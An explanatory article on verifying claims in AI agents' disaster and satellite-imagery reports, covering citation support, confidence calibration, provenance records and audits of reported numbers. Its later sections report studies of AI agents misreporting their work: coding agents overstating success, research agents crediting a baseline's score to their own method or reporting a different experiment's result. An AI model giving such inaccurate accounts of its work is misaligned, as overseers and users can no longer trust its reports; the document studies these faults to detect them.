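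Training can greatly improve the ratings of a model's disaster descriptions while barely improving its ability to count damaged buildings. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the DisasterM3 training set. Its descriptions' rating for factual correctness rose from 1.85 to 4.41, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the number of damaged buildings only rose from 34.2% to 34.3%. The model did learn some facts, since it identified 83.6% of disaster types after training, up from 66.6%.

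Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, measured wording and facts separately, using disaster photos from social media. They trained models of three sizes on reference answers. The table compares the two larger ones with GPT-5, which had no such training:

| Model | Overlap with the reference wording | Agreement with the reference facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.45 | 63.4 |
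| Trained model, 4 billion parameters | 42.72 | 59.6 |
| Trained model, 9 billion parameters | 44.18 | 65.7 |

The 9-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 by 17.73 points on similarity to the reference wording, but by only 2.3 points on factual agreement. The 4-billion-parameter model also matched the reference wording much more closely than GPT-5 did, but it agreed less with the facts. Diba and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the style of the references.

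DisasterAgent reads three examples rather than training on thousands, so style probably has a smaller effect. A simple experiment could measure this effect by replacing the three similar cases with three random ones from the same dataset. If the scores barely dropped, most of the benefit would come from style.

### What the citations prove

Li and colleagues report that 94.86% of 2,004 DisasterM3 samples and 85.32% of 988 RSCC samples contain at least one citation. Each DisasterM3 description has seven entries, including buildings, roads and vegetation, but an average of only 3.40 citations, so many entries probably have none. The RSCC descriptions average 1.93 citations, and about 145 have none.

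A citation supports a sentence if the cited evidence shows that the sentence is true. A program can count citations, but to judge support someone has to read the sentence and look at the cited images.

A report can cite an accurate claim that doesn't support its sentence. For example, it might say "The explosion destroyed the industrial district [2]" when claim 2 states that several roofs on the right side are damaged. The mask behind a claim can also be wrong. If a tool had outlined a swimming pool as a vehicle, the citation would lead to the outlined pool. A reader who opened the citation would spot the mistake, which is an advantage over a report without citations, but the system does not require anyone to open it before release.

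Statements that something did not happen are harder to support, because a single mask can show a blocked road but not that every road was clear. In their dataset, Diba and colleagues mark such phrases as absence statements instead of assigning them a region. They also label statements about how objects relate to each other as supported, unclear or contradicted. A disaster report could put the same labels next to its citations.

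Tests suggest that models often fail to match words to the right part of an image. Each model had to describe a photo and draw a box for each key phrase. A box counted only if it overlapped the reference box by at least 0.5 and its phrase was similar to the reference phrase. The best model scored 59.2 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 55.9. The tests used ground-level photos, which differ from satellite images, so DisasterAgent's error rate could be higher or lower.

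The 94.86% coverage figure would be the same whether the evidence supported 90% or 50% of the cited sentences. Reviewers could quickly check support itself by drawing 300 cited sentences at random and comparing each with its evidence. If the evidence supported 270 of them, the support rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, avoid part of this problem with their SIREN system. To count the damaged buildings with no clear road nearby, SIREN runs a short program that selects the damaged buildings, removes those within 40 metres of a clear road and counts the rest. It stores the result of every step. These steps are "the computation that produced the answer, not an explanation generated afterward". DisasterAgent's language model, by contrast, selects citations while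 generating the report.

On eight kinds of counting question about DisasterM3 scenes, SIREN made smaller errors than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. However, it answers single questions and does not write reports. Tracing every sentence of a report in this way would require a full computation record. The researchers also wrote the programs for these tests themselves. A traceable count can still be wrong, because if SIREN misses a building in the image, every later step will leave it out. Gupta and colleagues recommend using its answers to support expert assessment rather than replace it, and Wang and colleagues give similar advice for models trained on DisasterM3.

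### Confidence scores and margins of error

DisasterAgent's reference list shows a confidence score next to each claim. Li and colleagues do not report a calibration test, which would check whether, for example, about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are true. A score of 0.9 therefore may not mean that a claim has a 90% chance of being true.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score applies to a whole statement and doesn't give a range for a quantity, as a margin of error does (for example, 21,000 hectares plus or minus 6,000). If the statement is that a lake grew to about 2.2 times its size, a score of 0.95 may only reflect that the lake obviously grew. The score doesn't show whether the true figure could be 1.8 or 2.6.

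The cut-off also removes information that a reader might want. A true claim about slight damage to a bridge could score 0.6 and be dropped, and the reader would never learn that the agent had evaluated it. Listing the rejected claims at the end of the report would solve this with little extra work.

### From 79,039 to 173,648 pixels of water

In one RSCC scene of a flood, the water mask contains 79,039 pixels before the flood and 173,648 after it, a ratio of 2.197. DisasterAgent's report cites a claim that the water expanded to about 2.2 times its earlier extent. The citation is useful here because it leads to both masks, so anyone can inspect them and repeat the division.

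The ratio applies only to the part of the flood inside the image. RSCC images measure 512 by 512 pixels, so water covered 30% of the frame before the flood and 66% after it. If the water continues past the edge, the whole lake or river may have grown by a larger or smaller factor. The ratio could not have exceeded 3.3, even if the flood had covered every pixel.

The ratio also has no margin of error, because nobody measured the errors in the two masks. Suppose each area has a standard error of 10% and the two errors are independent. The relative errors then combine as follows:

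relative standard error of the ratio = √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141

standard error = 2.197 × 0.141 = 0.31

95% margin of error = 1.96 × 0.31 = 0.61

The water would then have grown to about 2.2 times its earlier extent, with a range of 1.6 to 2.8. The label "expanded" would still hold, because the whole range is above the threshold of 1.5. With standard errors of 15%, the range would be 1.3 to 3.1, and the label would be in doubt.

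The two errors may be correlated, since the same tool drew both masks. If it always draws shorelines slightly too wide, both areas are too large, and part of the error cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 would shrink the margin to about 0.4.

Muddy water could cause a worse problem, because the tool might outline the clear lake correctly but miss some of the brown floodwater. If it missed 15% of the floodwater, the true ratio would be about 2.6. A margin for random error would not include this bias. To measure it, people would have to label a sample of points in both images, as the analysts did for forest loss.

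Without those labels, the evidence supports a more modest statement:

The tool mapped water over about 30% of the image before the flood and 66% after it. The error in these figures is unknown.

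## A provenance record that links each claim to a computed step

DisasterAgent's citations lead to outlined regions in the images, but the language model chooses the citations while it writes. A provenance record is a stricter link that connects a claim to the number behind it, the number to the code that calculated it, and the code to the source data.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a provenance record as it works. The agent analyses tables, such as sales or payment data, rather than satellite images, but a geospatial agent could use the same method because a mask or a pixel count is also a variable in a program.

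### How VeriGraph builds the record

The record is a graph with two kinds of node. A data node is a source file or a value that the agent's code calculated, and a claim node is a sentence.

VeriGraph traces the links between data nodes automatically. After each block of code runs, it compares the program's variables with those that existed before the block ran, and it reads the code to find which variables went into each new one. It also keeps the source files and every block of code in order, so a reviewer can recompute any value by rerunning the blocks up to the one that produced it.

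The language model creates the claim nodes with two commands:

- **Bind** turns a computed value into a claim. The model writes a sentence with a gap, such as "Warehouse A will stock out in … days", and names the variable that fills the gap. The program inserts the value and stores a copy of it. It rejects any sentence without a gap.
- **Infer** derives a claim from earlier claims. The model lists the premises, the conclusion and its reasoning. The program rejects premises that are not existing claims, but it does not check whether the conclusion follows from them.

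In one example, a user asks which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 units and sells 30 a day, and a delivery takes six days. The agent calculates that A will run out in four days, two days before a delivery could arrive, and that the other two warehouses will not run short. It links these results to three claims and infers a fourth, that A should be restocked first.

When the agent submits its final claims, VeriGraph follows the links backward from those claims and keeps only the nodes that lead to them. A final claim is traceable if its path ends at raw data. Jin and colleagues conclude that every final claim is traceable, since "bind" accepts only existing variables and "infer" accepts only existing claims.

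Passing the test does not guarantee that a value came from a data file, because the model can type a number into a variable. In the warehouse example, the model typed the whole table into the code instead of loading it from a file. If it had typed 210 units instead of 120, warehouse A would have appeared to have seven days of stock, and "bind" would have accepted that claim.

For longer reports, a language model then turns the final claims into prose. It is instructed to use only those claims and not to invent facts. An instruction is a weaker safeguard than the checks on "bind", so a program should still compare the numbers in the finished text with those in the claims.

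### 87.61% of claims supported

Jin and colleagues measured how many claims in an agent's answers its own record supports. A language model first splits each answer into single claims. For each claim, a program picks the parts of the record that share the most numbers and words with it. Another call to a language model then judges whether those parts are enough to support the claim. The grounding rate is

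supported claims / all claims in the answers

The table compares this rate with the agents' overall scores on four sets of data-analysis tasks. "Ordinary agent" means a model that writes and runs code without building a graph.

| System | Grounding rate | Overall task score |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph (8 billion parameters) | 87.61% | 73.68 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary agent | 78.52% | 72.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary agent | 73.57% | 73.22 |
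| Qwen3-8B, ordinary agent | 59.52% | 62.35 |
| VeriGraph without training on complete tasks | 95.01% | 37.78 |
| VeriGraph with reinforcement learning only on final answers | 76.46% | 65.35 |

VeriGraph leads GPT-5.4, the best ordinary agent on this measure, by 9.09 percentage points. The paper's text gives the lead as 14.04 points, but that is the gap to Claude Opus 4.5. VeriGraph started from Qwen3-8B, so the graph and the training together raised that model's rate by 28 points.

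The comparison probably favours VeriGraph, because the judge received claims already written as sentences, whereas for an ordinary agent it had to find support in excerpts from a log of thoughts, code and printed results. If VeriGraph's final claims were among those sentences, as the paper's definition of the graph suggests, the judge could count a sentence as supported because it repeated its own claim node.

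The judge also never reran the code or opened the source data, so the grounding rate does not measure whether claims are true. It also does not measure whether they answer the question. The version without training on complete tasks had the highest rate, 95.01%, but failed most of its tasks. An agent can get a high rate by making a few safe statements and leaving out what the user wanted to know.

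The last row shows how the choice of training rewards affected VeriGraph's grounding rate, which was 85.29% before reinforcement learning. The rate fell to 76.46% when training rewarded only good final answers, but rose to 87.61% when training also rewarded working code and valid inferences.

### A payments report with 33 final claims

The longest published example is a report on 138,236 card payments from 2023. The agent received seven files and a request to summarise the notable points. It took 29 rounds of reasoning and code, and it submitted 33 final claims.

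One claim is that customers disputed 42.28% of the 25,463 payments with the authorisation code G as fraudulent, and almost none of the others. A reviewer who doubts this can go to the line of code that calculated it. The figure is also consistent with the overall dispute rate in another claim, since 42.28% of 25,463 is about 10,766 payments, or 7.79% of the total.

Another claim, that the fee rates range from 10% to 99%, is just as traceable but wrong by a factor of 100. The data come from a benchmark by the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face, introduced in *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025). *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025) reproduces the definitions of the data fields, which give the variable part of a fee as the payment multiplied by the rate and divided by 10,000. A rate of 99 on a €100 payment is therefore 99 cents, and the true range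 is 0.10% to 0.99%. The agent in *DS-STAR* (2025) did divide by 10,000 when it worked on the same data.

A reviewer who followed the link for this claim would find a correct calculation, because the smallest and largest values in the column are 10 and 99. The error is the percent sign, which the model added in its sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check on "bind" "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". Egg and colleagues found that agents often start calculating before reading the documentation that defines the terms.

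In the report, 8 a.m. has the highest dispute rate between 8 and 10 a.m., at 6.43%. Jin and colleagues refer to an hourly fraud peak, but 8 a.m. cannot be the peak of the day, because the overall rate is 7.79% and at least one other hour must therefore have a higher rate.

The report also infers that fraud is concentrated in code G, in credit cards and in one combination of merchant and card brand, and states that the three findings identify these risks independently. But disputes are practically absent from other codes and from non-credit cards, so the disputed payments with code G are almost all the same payments as the disputed credit card payments. A reviewer can use the graph to find the exact step where the word "independently" entered the report, but still has to notice the problem.

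### What geospatial records already contain

Mapping agencies and satellite data providers have kept processing histories for decades, usually under the name "lineage". Four formats are relevant here.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as an image or a mask. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent bears responsibility and can be a person, an organisation or software. A sentence in a report can also be an entity, so the format could record which number the sentence came from.

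However, PROV does not require a link at that level of detail, so a publisher could record only that a report came from two images. The standard also leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, an agent might load a cloud mask but never apply it.

ISO 19115, the international standard for describing geographic data, records lineage as sources and process steps. According to NASA, the standard's second part added the outputs of each step and details of the algorithm. A producer can also record the reason for a step, its date and who was responsible. But *ISO Lineage*, a page from ESIP, a network of Earth science data specialists, lists a text description as the only compulsory part of a process step. "Water extracted from satellite imagery"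 would satisfy that requirement without giving the threshold. The lineage also describes a dataset, such as a water map, not a sentence about it.

The SpatioTemporal Asset Catalog (STAC) is a common format for catalogues of satellite images. STAC lists an extension for processing history, which had reached version 1.2.0 in May 2024. According to Terradue's documentation, its fields include the processing level, the names and versions of the software, and a free-text account of how the data was produced. A program can't rerun the processing from that free-text account, though it can compare the version numbers. CoRE Stack's *Building Reproducible Geospatial Pipelines* criticises STAC for linking each dataset only to its immediate parents, and proposes an extension that records the whole chain of algorithms and parameters.

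openEO comes closest to a record that someone can rerun. It is a common language for processing satellite data on remote servers. A process graph in openEO lists each operation, its settings and the operation that supplies its input. An example from DHIS2, a health data platform, has two operations: one loads hourly temperatures, and the other averages them by day. Users can run the same graph at several providers, according to OGC, the geospatial standards body that adopted openEO as a community standard.

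The graph in that example specifies a data collection but not a fixed version of it, so a later run could use different data. The graph also ends with a result such as a map or a table, so the report can be wrong even when the graph is correct, for example if an agent describes a daily average as a daily maximum.

*ANASSA* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents that work with maps, separates checking whether a dataset meets technical requirements from checking whether admissible evidence supports a particular claim. A map can pass the first check and still be too old or too coarse for the decision at hand. The existing formats mostly support the first check, and a command like "bind" could add the missing link to the sentence that states the claim.

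### A complete record for one sentence about a lake

Suppose an agent reports that a lake shrank by about 12% in a year. The lake, the software names and all the figures below are invented. The image identifiers follow the real Landsat format, which gives the date the satellite took the image, then the date USGS processed it. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file changes.

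| Step | Inputs and settings | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | LC09_L2SP_199033_20250614_20250616_02_T1 and LC09_L2SP_199033_20260617_20260619_02_T1, with checksums | Two images with 30-metre pixels |
| 2. Study area | lake_boundary_v3, with checksum | 60,000 pixels |
| 3. Cloud mask | Quality layer of each image; keep only pixels that are clear in both | 57,000 pixels |
| 4. Water mask | WaterTool 2.3.1; (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared) above 0 | 50,000 water pixels in 2025, 44,000 in 2026 |
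| 5. Area | Water pixels × 0.09 hectares | 4,500 and 3,960 hectares, a loss of 12.0% |
| 6. Reference sample | 400 random pixels that an analyst labelled in sharper images; lake_labels_v1, with checksum | Labels for both dates |
| 7. Estimate | AreaTool 1.8, with the formulas below | Loss of 12.1%, margin of error 1.1 points |
| 8. Sentence | Language model version, instructions, and links to steps 1, 3 and 7 | The sentence below |

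> The part of the lake visible in both images shrank by about 12% between 14 June 2025 and 17 June 2026 (95% confidence interval: 11% to 13%).

The words "visible in both images" matter because clouds hid 3,000 pixels. The loss would be about 17% if all of those had dried out and about 6% if all had turned from land to water.

The estimate in step 7 corrects the pixel count in the same way as the forest-loss example. The analyst checked some pixels from each class of the map:

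| Map label | Pixels | Checked | Dried out | Water both times | Land both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water both times | 44,000 | 200 | 1 | 199 | 0 |
| Water in 2025 only | 6,000 | 120 | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| Land both times | 7,000 | 80 | 2 | 0 | 78 |

water in 2025 = 44,000 + 6,000 + 7,000 × 2/80 = 50,175 pixels

dried out = 44,000 × 1/200 + 6,000 × 114/120 + 7,000 × 2/80 = 6,095 pixels

loss = 6,095 / 50,175 = 12.1%

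For the margin of error, each checked pixel gets a value z. It equals 1 if the pixel dried out and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1215 if the pixel was water in 2025. With N pixels in a class, n of them checked, and s² the variance of z among those, the standard error is

square root of the sum over the classes of (N² × s² / n), divided by 50,175

The three classes contribute about 48,400, 14,370 and 11,670, which sum to 74,440. The square root of that sum is 273. Dividing 273 by 50,175 gives 0.54%, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin of 1.1 percentage points.

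Existing formats can hold most of this record. A STAC catalogue could describe the images and masks, an openEO graph could run steps 3 to 5, and PROV could connect everything, including the sentence.

### Changes that would break the claim

A checking program can rerun the steps in order and compare each output with the stored one. The first mismatch identifies the step to inspect. In each case in the next table, a single step ran differently from its entry in the record.

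| Step | What actually ran | Loss in the report | What a rerun from the record would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | An image from September 2026 instead of June | 18.0% | 44,000 water pixels in 2026, not 41,000 |
| Cloud mask | Each year kept all of its own clear pixels | 14.4% | 50,000 and 44,000 water pixels, not 52,000 and 44,500 |
| Water mask | A threshold of 0.2 instead of 0 | 16.0% | 50,000 and 44,000 water pixels, not 49,500 and 41,600 |
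| Area | Division by the 2026 area | 13.6% | The same areas, but a loss of 12.0% |
| Estimate | Pooled labels, ignoring the size of each class | 36.3% | The same labels, but a loss of 12.1% |
| Sentence | "Lost 12% of its volume" | 12% | No mismatch |

A wrong pixel size in step 5 would change the hectares but not the percentage, because it cancels out.

The error in the last row is the hardest to catch automatically. A program can check that the 12 in the sentence matches the 12.1 in step 7, but only someone who reads the sentence will notice that "volume" should be "surface area", which is what step 7 calculated.

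Mismatches like those in the other rows are most likely when a person or a language model writes the record afterwards from memory or from a plan. VeriGraph largely avoids this by saving the code that ran.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

If the agent chose the September image and recorded that choice, a rerun would produce 18.0% again. To find the problem, a reviewer would have to question the date or rerun the steps with a June image. The same applies if the water tool labels a cloud shadow as water, because the record would accurately link the claim to a wrong mask.

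Even a perfect provenance record would preserve many of the errors that geospatial agents make. Zhang and colleagues looked for the first wrong step in 72 failed runs of the six leading models in their EarthRecord test, and 42 of the runs had errors of this kind. In 15 of them, the agent calculated a different quantity from the one in the question, for instance by using the wrong months for winter. In the other 27, the analysis was at fault, such as a poor map of the change or a wrong judgment about its cause.

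A provenance record would make errors easier to find. For example, a reader could look up which months the agent counted as winter when the sentence in the report doesn't specify them. *GeoFaham* (2026), which describes a system of agents for disaster response, includes a score for whether an evaluator can determine which data, code and steps produced an answer. An agent could get full marks on this score and still give the wrong answer.

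### When nobody can repeat the calculation

Satellite archives change. USGS plans a new version of its Landsat temperature data, and rerunning the pipeline with it could give different temperatures even if the original report was right. W3C warns that provenance is hard to state precisely for things that change, such as the data behind a daily weather report.

Checksums help to explain a mismatch. If the checksum of an image has changed, the archive has probably replaced the file. If all the inputs are identical and the output differs, the cause is more likely the software or the computer it runs on. But a checksum can't restore the old file, so it is safest to keep a copy of the pixels that the agent used.

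A provider may withdraw the language model that planned the analysis, and even the same model may write different code the next time. The record should therefore contain the code as well as the user's question, so that someone can rerun the calculation without the language model and compare the result with the stored sentence. If a language model also interpreted the images, for example by deciding whether an object was a crane, that step may be impossible to repeat exactly, and the record can only preserve the model's answer.

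### Storage, speed and secrecy

The data for the lake calculation takes little storage. The calculation uses three layers of each image (green, near-infrared and quality) at two bytes per pixel, so 60,000 pixels in each of two images take up 0.72 megabytes. Keeping the same layers for both complete images, at about 37 million pixels each, would take roughly 440 megabytes before compression. A service that monitors thousands of lakes every week would have good reason to keep only the pixels inside each boundary.

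Storing software versions in the record can also help users identify which images to process again after an algorithm changes, according to CATALYST's *About Lineage Traceability*, the documentation for a commercial image-processing system.

VeriGraph took an average of 528 seconds per task on research reports like the one about payments. Shortening the history the model rereads at each step cut this to 413 seconds, but the reports' average score fell from 3.31 to 3.02 out of 5. Jin and colleagues found that building the graph adds time on long tasks. A few extra minutes would rarely matter for a report on a lake, but they could for a flood warning.

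Checking a provenance record takes longer than building it. At three minutes per claim, a person would need 99 minutes to check the 33 claims in the payments report. A reviewer with less time could start with the claims that would change a decision and use a program to compare the numbers.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full record can reveal which satellite took an image, what it can detect and which places its owner watches. A company may also want to protect its water-detection model. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on evidence at the International Criminal Court, argues that satellite material from governments and companies still needs a transparent method, even though its origin is often better documented than that of a social media video. Under its proposed framework, an opponent would need a more specific objection to an image with a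 documented processing history. The court would still have to decide whether the image, processed and interpreted in that way, supports the conclusion.

A publisher could show the complete record to a few trusted reviewers and give everyone else the sentence, the margin of error and a checksum of the record. If the record later became public, anyone could use the checksum to confirm that nobody had altered it. Until then, outside readers would have to rely on the reviewers, since a checksum can't show whether the water mask was right.

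## Audits of the numbers in reports written by AI agents

A provenance record lets a reader trace a number, but an auditor can also start from a finished report and work backwards. Several studies from 2026 did this for financial questions, research papers and software work. None covers maps, but a geospatial report could contain the same faults.

### Four faults in a sentence with a number

Suppose a pipeline finds that the north district lost 12.4 square kilometres of forest in 2025 and the south district lost 34.1. The north started the year with 400 square kilometres of forest. An agent that reports these results could go wrong in four ways:

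| Fault | What the agent writes | Automatic check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | "The east district lost 21.7 square kilometres." (The pipeline never measured the east.) | Search the pipeline's output for 21.7 |
| Real number, wrong meaning | "The north district lost 34.1 square kilometres." | Compare the district, date and unit in the sentence with those stored beside the number |
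| Wrong calculation | "The north district lost 31% of its forest." | Recalculate 12.4 / 400, which gives 3.1% |
| Overstated conclusion | "The north district lost 3.1% of its forest, so the logging ban has failed." | No fixed rule, but a language model that reads the agent's log may notice that nothing in it concerns the ban |

The first check is the easiest to build, but the audits suggest that it looks for one of the rarer faults.

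### Misplaced numbers outnumber invented ones

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 research papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. To test whether the false results in such papers are fabricated, as commentators often say, the researchers took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for each one in the files that the agent's experiments had produced.

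Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 divided as follows:

- 158 came from the result that the paper described.
- 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.
- 6 were not in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values that the agent described incorrectly. The share drops to 81% after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample. In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. In other cases, the agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. The agent may not have invented the six missing numbers either, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it. A second person independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on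 94% of them, though both were on the research team.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found a similar pattern in finance. They asked three models 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each model searched the documents, quoted the figures it needed, chose formulas and wrote a short report. For every number in the report, the audit records the source passage, the meaning, the derivation and the first stage at which an error is visible. The meaning consists of the company, the quantity, the period, the unit and the scope (one firm or a whole group, for example). The audit then scores the value and the meaning separately:

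| Model | Numbers scored | Value matches the source | Meaning is right | Right value, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

For one question, GPT-6 Astra had to report how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which was the holding of a single firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645. The error first appeared when the model picked out the figures to quote, before it calculated or wrote anything.

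Questions about group totals were the hardest for all three models. They gave the right meaning for only 42% to 49% of the numbers in these answers, compared with 88% to 100% when the question was about one firm's position on the same form. Half of the wrong group figures were one firm's own holding. The questions cover only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain. An agent could make the same mistake with a lake that spans two satellite images by reporting the area in one image as the area of the whole lake.

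Zhu and colleagues' category of right values with wrong meanings also includes some wrong calculations. In 179 of the 394 cases, the arithmetic was correct but the inputs or the formula were wrong, so repeating the calculation would give the same wrong answer. DeepSeek's model, for example, had to report how the value of an investor's largest position had changed. It subtracted two values for Alphabet shares, but the largest position was an index fund. The test provides little evidence about plain arithmetic mistakes, because a program did the models' arithmetic.

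### Why it isn't enough to find the number

In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a check that searched the files for each reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The files contain so many values that even deliberately wrong numbers matched one 88% of the time.

A large table of map statistics would cause the same problem. Suppose a table lists forest loss for 300 districts to one decimal place, and the values are spread at random over 300 possible ones. The chance that any given wrong value appears somewhere in the table is

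1 − (299/300)³⁰⁰ = 63%

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. It takes the words around the number in the paper and the labels attached to each matching value in the files, and calculates

score = words in common / √(words in either × words around the number)

The checker certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats ten decoys, slightly different values put through the same test. For 34.1, the decoys would run from 33.1 to 35.1. People confirmed 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers the checker certified.

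The checker could still miss a wrong district in a tidy table. For example, a report might falsely state that the north lost 34.1 square kilometres, with the surrounding words "north, forest, loss, 2025", when the matching value in the table is labelled "south, forest, loss, 2025". Three words are shared and five appear in either set, so the score is 3 / √(5 × 4) = 0.67, far above the cut-off. If the table contains no decoy value, the checker would certify the false number. A better rule for maps would use the words to look up the north's entry for 2025, then compare its value with the one in the sentence.

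The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. Requiring both the checker and the model to accept a number worked best. Among numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were right.

The checker certified only about 23% of all results. In the final test sample, people could trace 19 of the 31 numbers it left uncertified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending such numbers to a person. A system without human review can't do that, so it would have to either delete most of its numbers, many of them correct, or publish them uncertified.

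Audits can also be wrong. An early version of Zhu and colleagues' scoring program counted only 70.8% of Claude's numbers as having the right meaning. After the researchers fixed faults in the program, it scored the same answers at 93.8%. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 numbers from the three models, and the results implied that 88.0% of all scored numbers had the right meaning, close to the program's 90.6%.

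### What a 5% tolerance lets through

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher pass rate for a Google system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system links each number it writes to the line of the experiment log it came from, and a program then compares the two. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and the researchers found at most four real mismatches.

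The program accepts any number within 5% of the logged value. Applied to geospatial reports, that tolerance would allow some serious errors:

| Logged value | Values that pass | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir of 180 hectares in both May and June | 171 to 189 hectares | The report gives 171 for May and 189 for June, which implies growth of 10.5% |
| Forest loss of 20,500 hectares | 19,475 to 21,525 hectares | The report gives 19,600, so the country appears to have met a limit of 20,000 |
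| Map accuracy of 97% | 92.2% to 101.9% | The report gives 99%, which cuts the error rate from 3% to 1% |
| Ground temperature of 313.15 K (40 °C) | 297.5 to 328.8 K (24 to 56 °C) | Any value in the range reported for Ras Al Khaimah passes |
| Latitude of 25.8° | 24.5° to 27.1° | The location is off by up to 143 kilometres |

The temperature row also shows that the result depends on the unit. If the log gave the same temperature in Celsius, only values from 38 to 42 °C would pass.

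The program also checks up to three lines above and below the tagged line. In a log with one district per line, a sentence about one district could therefore pass because its number matches one on any of the six surrounding lines.

Most of the 627 claims may match the log exactly, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell. Zhu et al. and Alfaqeeh et al. use a stricter rule that allows only for rounding. Under that rule, "180 hectares" would need a logged value between 179.5 and 180.5. Map reports should use it too, even when the measurement has a wide margin of error, because the rule only tests whether the agent copied the estimate correctly, not whether the estimate is accurate.

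In a more independent test, Meng and colleagues reran the submitted code and compared the result with each paper's main score. All 12 of the ScientistOne papers they could test this way passed. For four other systems, 5 to 11 of 12 papers passed. Four papers by one of these systems, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, reported a score from a different experiment. In one of them, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39.

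### Citations that a model chooses for itself

ScientistOne's model tags its sources as it writes, and DisasterAgent's model also chooses its own citations. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested how well models can identify the evidence for an answer. They gave each model a document, a question and the answer, and asked which sentences the answer came from. Then they asked the question again, supplying only those sentences. They counted the evidence as verifiable if the answer stayed the same.

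The evidence passed this test in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, averaged over five sets of 500 questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the evidence chosen by models is not verifiable, but that fits only Gemini 2 Flash, at 47%. The share was 35% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for GPT-4o. All three models are old, and current ones may do better.

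When an answer fails this check, the reader has to search the whole document to verify it, though the answer may still be right. Passing is only weak evidence that the citation supports the answer, because a model asked when a paper appeared could cite an entry in the paper's reference list that happens to have the same year.

The test works especially badly for averages. Lin and colleagues point out that the number 3 alone reproduces the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Similarly, one pixel at 40 °C could count as evidence for a citywide mean of 40 °C. A report needs the stored calculation over all the pixels to support an average from a map.

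### Reports that claim too much success

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). The most common fault was an overstated conclusion, which is also the hardest to catch with fixed rules.

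In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated the success of the work, 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version, and 3.2% misreported a quantity. For example, one agent added four files to an existing six and reported 14. The set includes only claims that users questioned, so it probably understates errors that are hard to notice, such as wrong numbers.

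In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it came from the old version of the software, which was still running. A geospatial agent could similarly upload a new flood map to a test server and report that the evacuation map was up to date. Every number on the new map might be right, but the evacuation team would still be using the old one.

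A language model can catch many of these claims if it has a full record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a checklist based on the patterns they had found. It detected 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without the checklist, it detected 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

Wording is harder to check than actions. ScientistOne's verifier did not reliably catch exaggerations such as "near-optimal". It also passed a paper that described a search guided by a language model, although the submitted code did not use a language model.

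### Which results should carry over to maps

Searching for a value should have the same weakness with geospatial pipelines, because the weakness comes from having many numbers to match, and these pipelines can easily produce a number for every district, date and land-cover class. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would also need changes. It ignores data files with more than 200 rows, so it could not certify a figure found only in a table of 300 districts.

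The balance between misplaced and invented numbers may be different in geospatial reports. The research agents could mix up thousands of values, whereas the model that wrote the temperature report received only four statistics. If such a model writes any other temperature, it has probably calculated or invented it. Researchers would have to trace a few hundred numbers from geospatial reports by hand to measure the balance.

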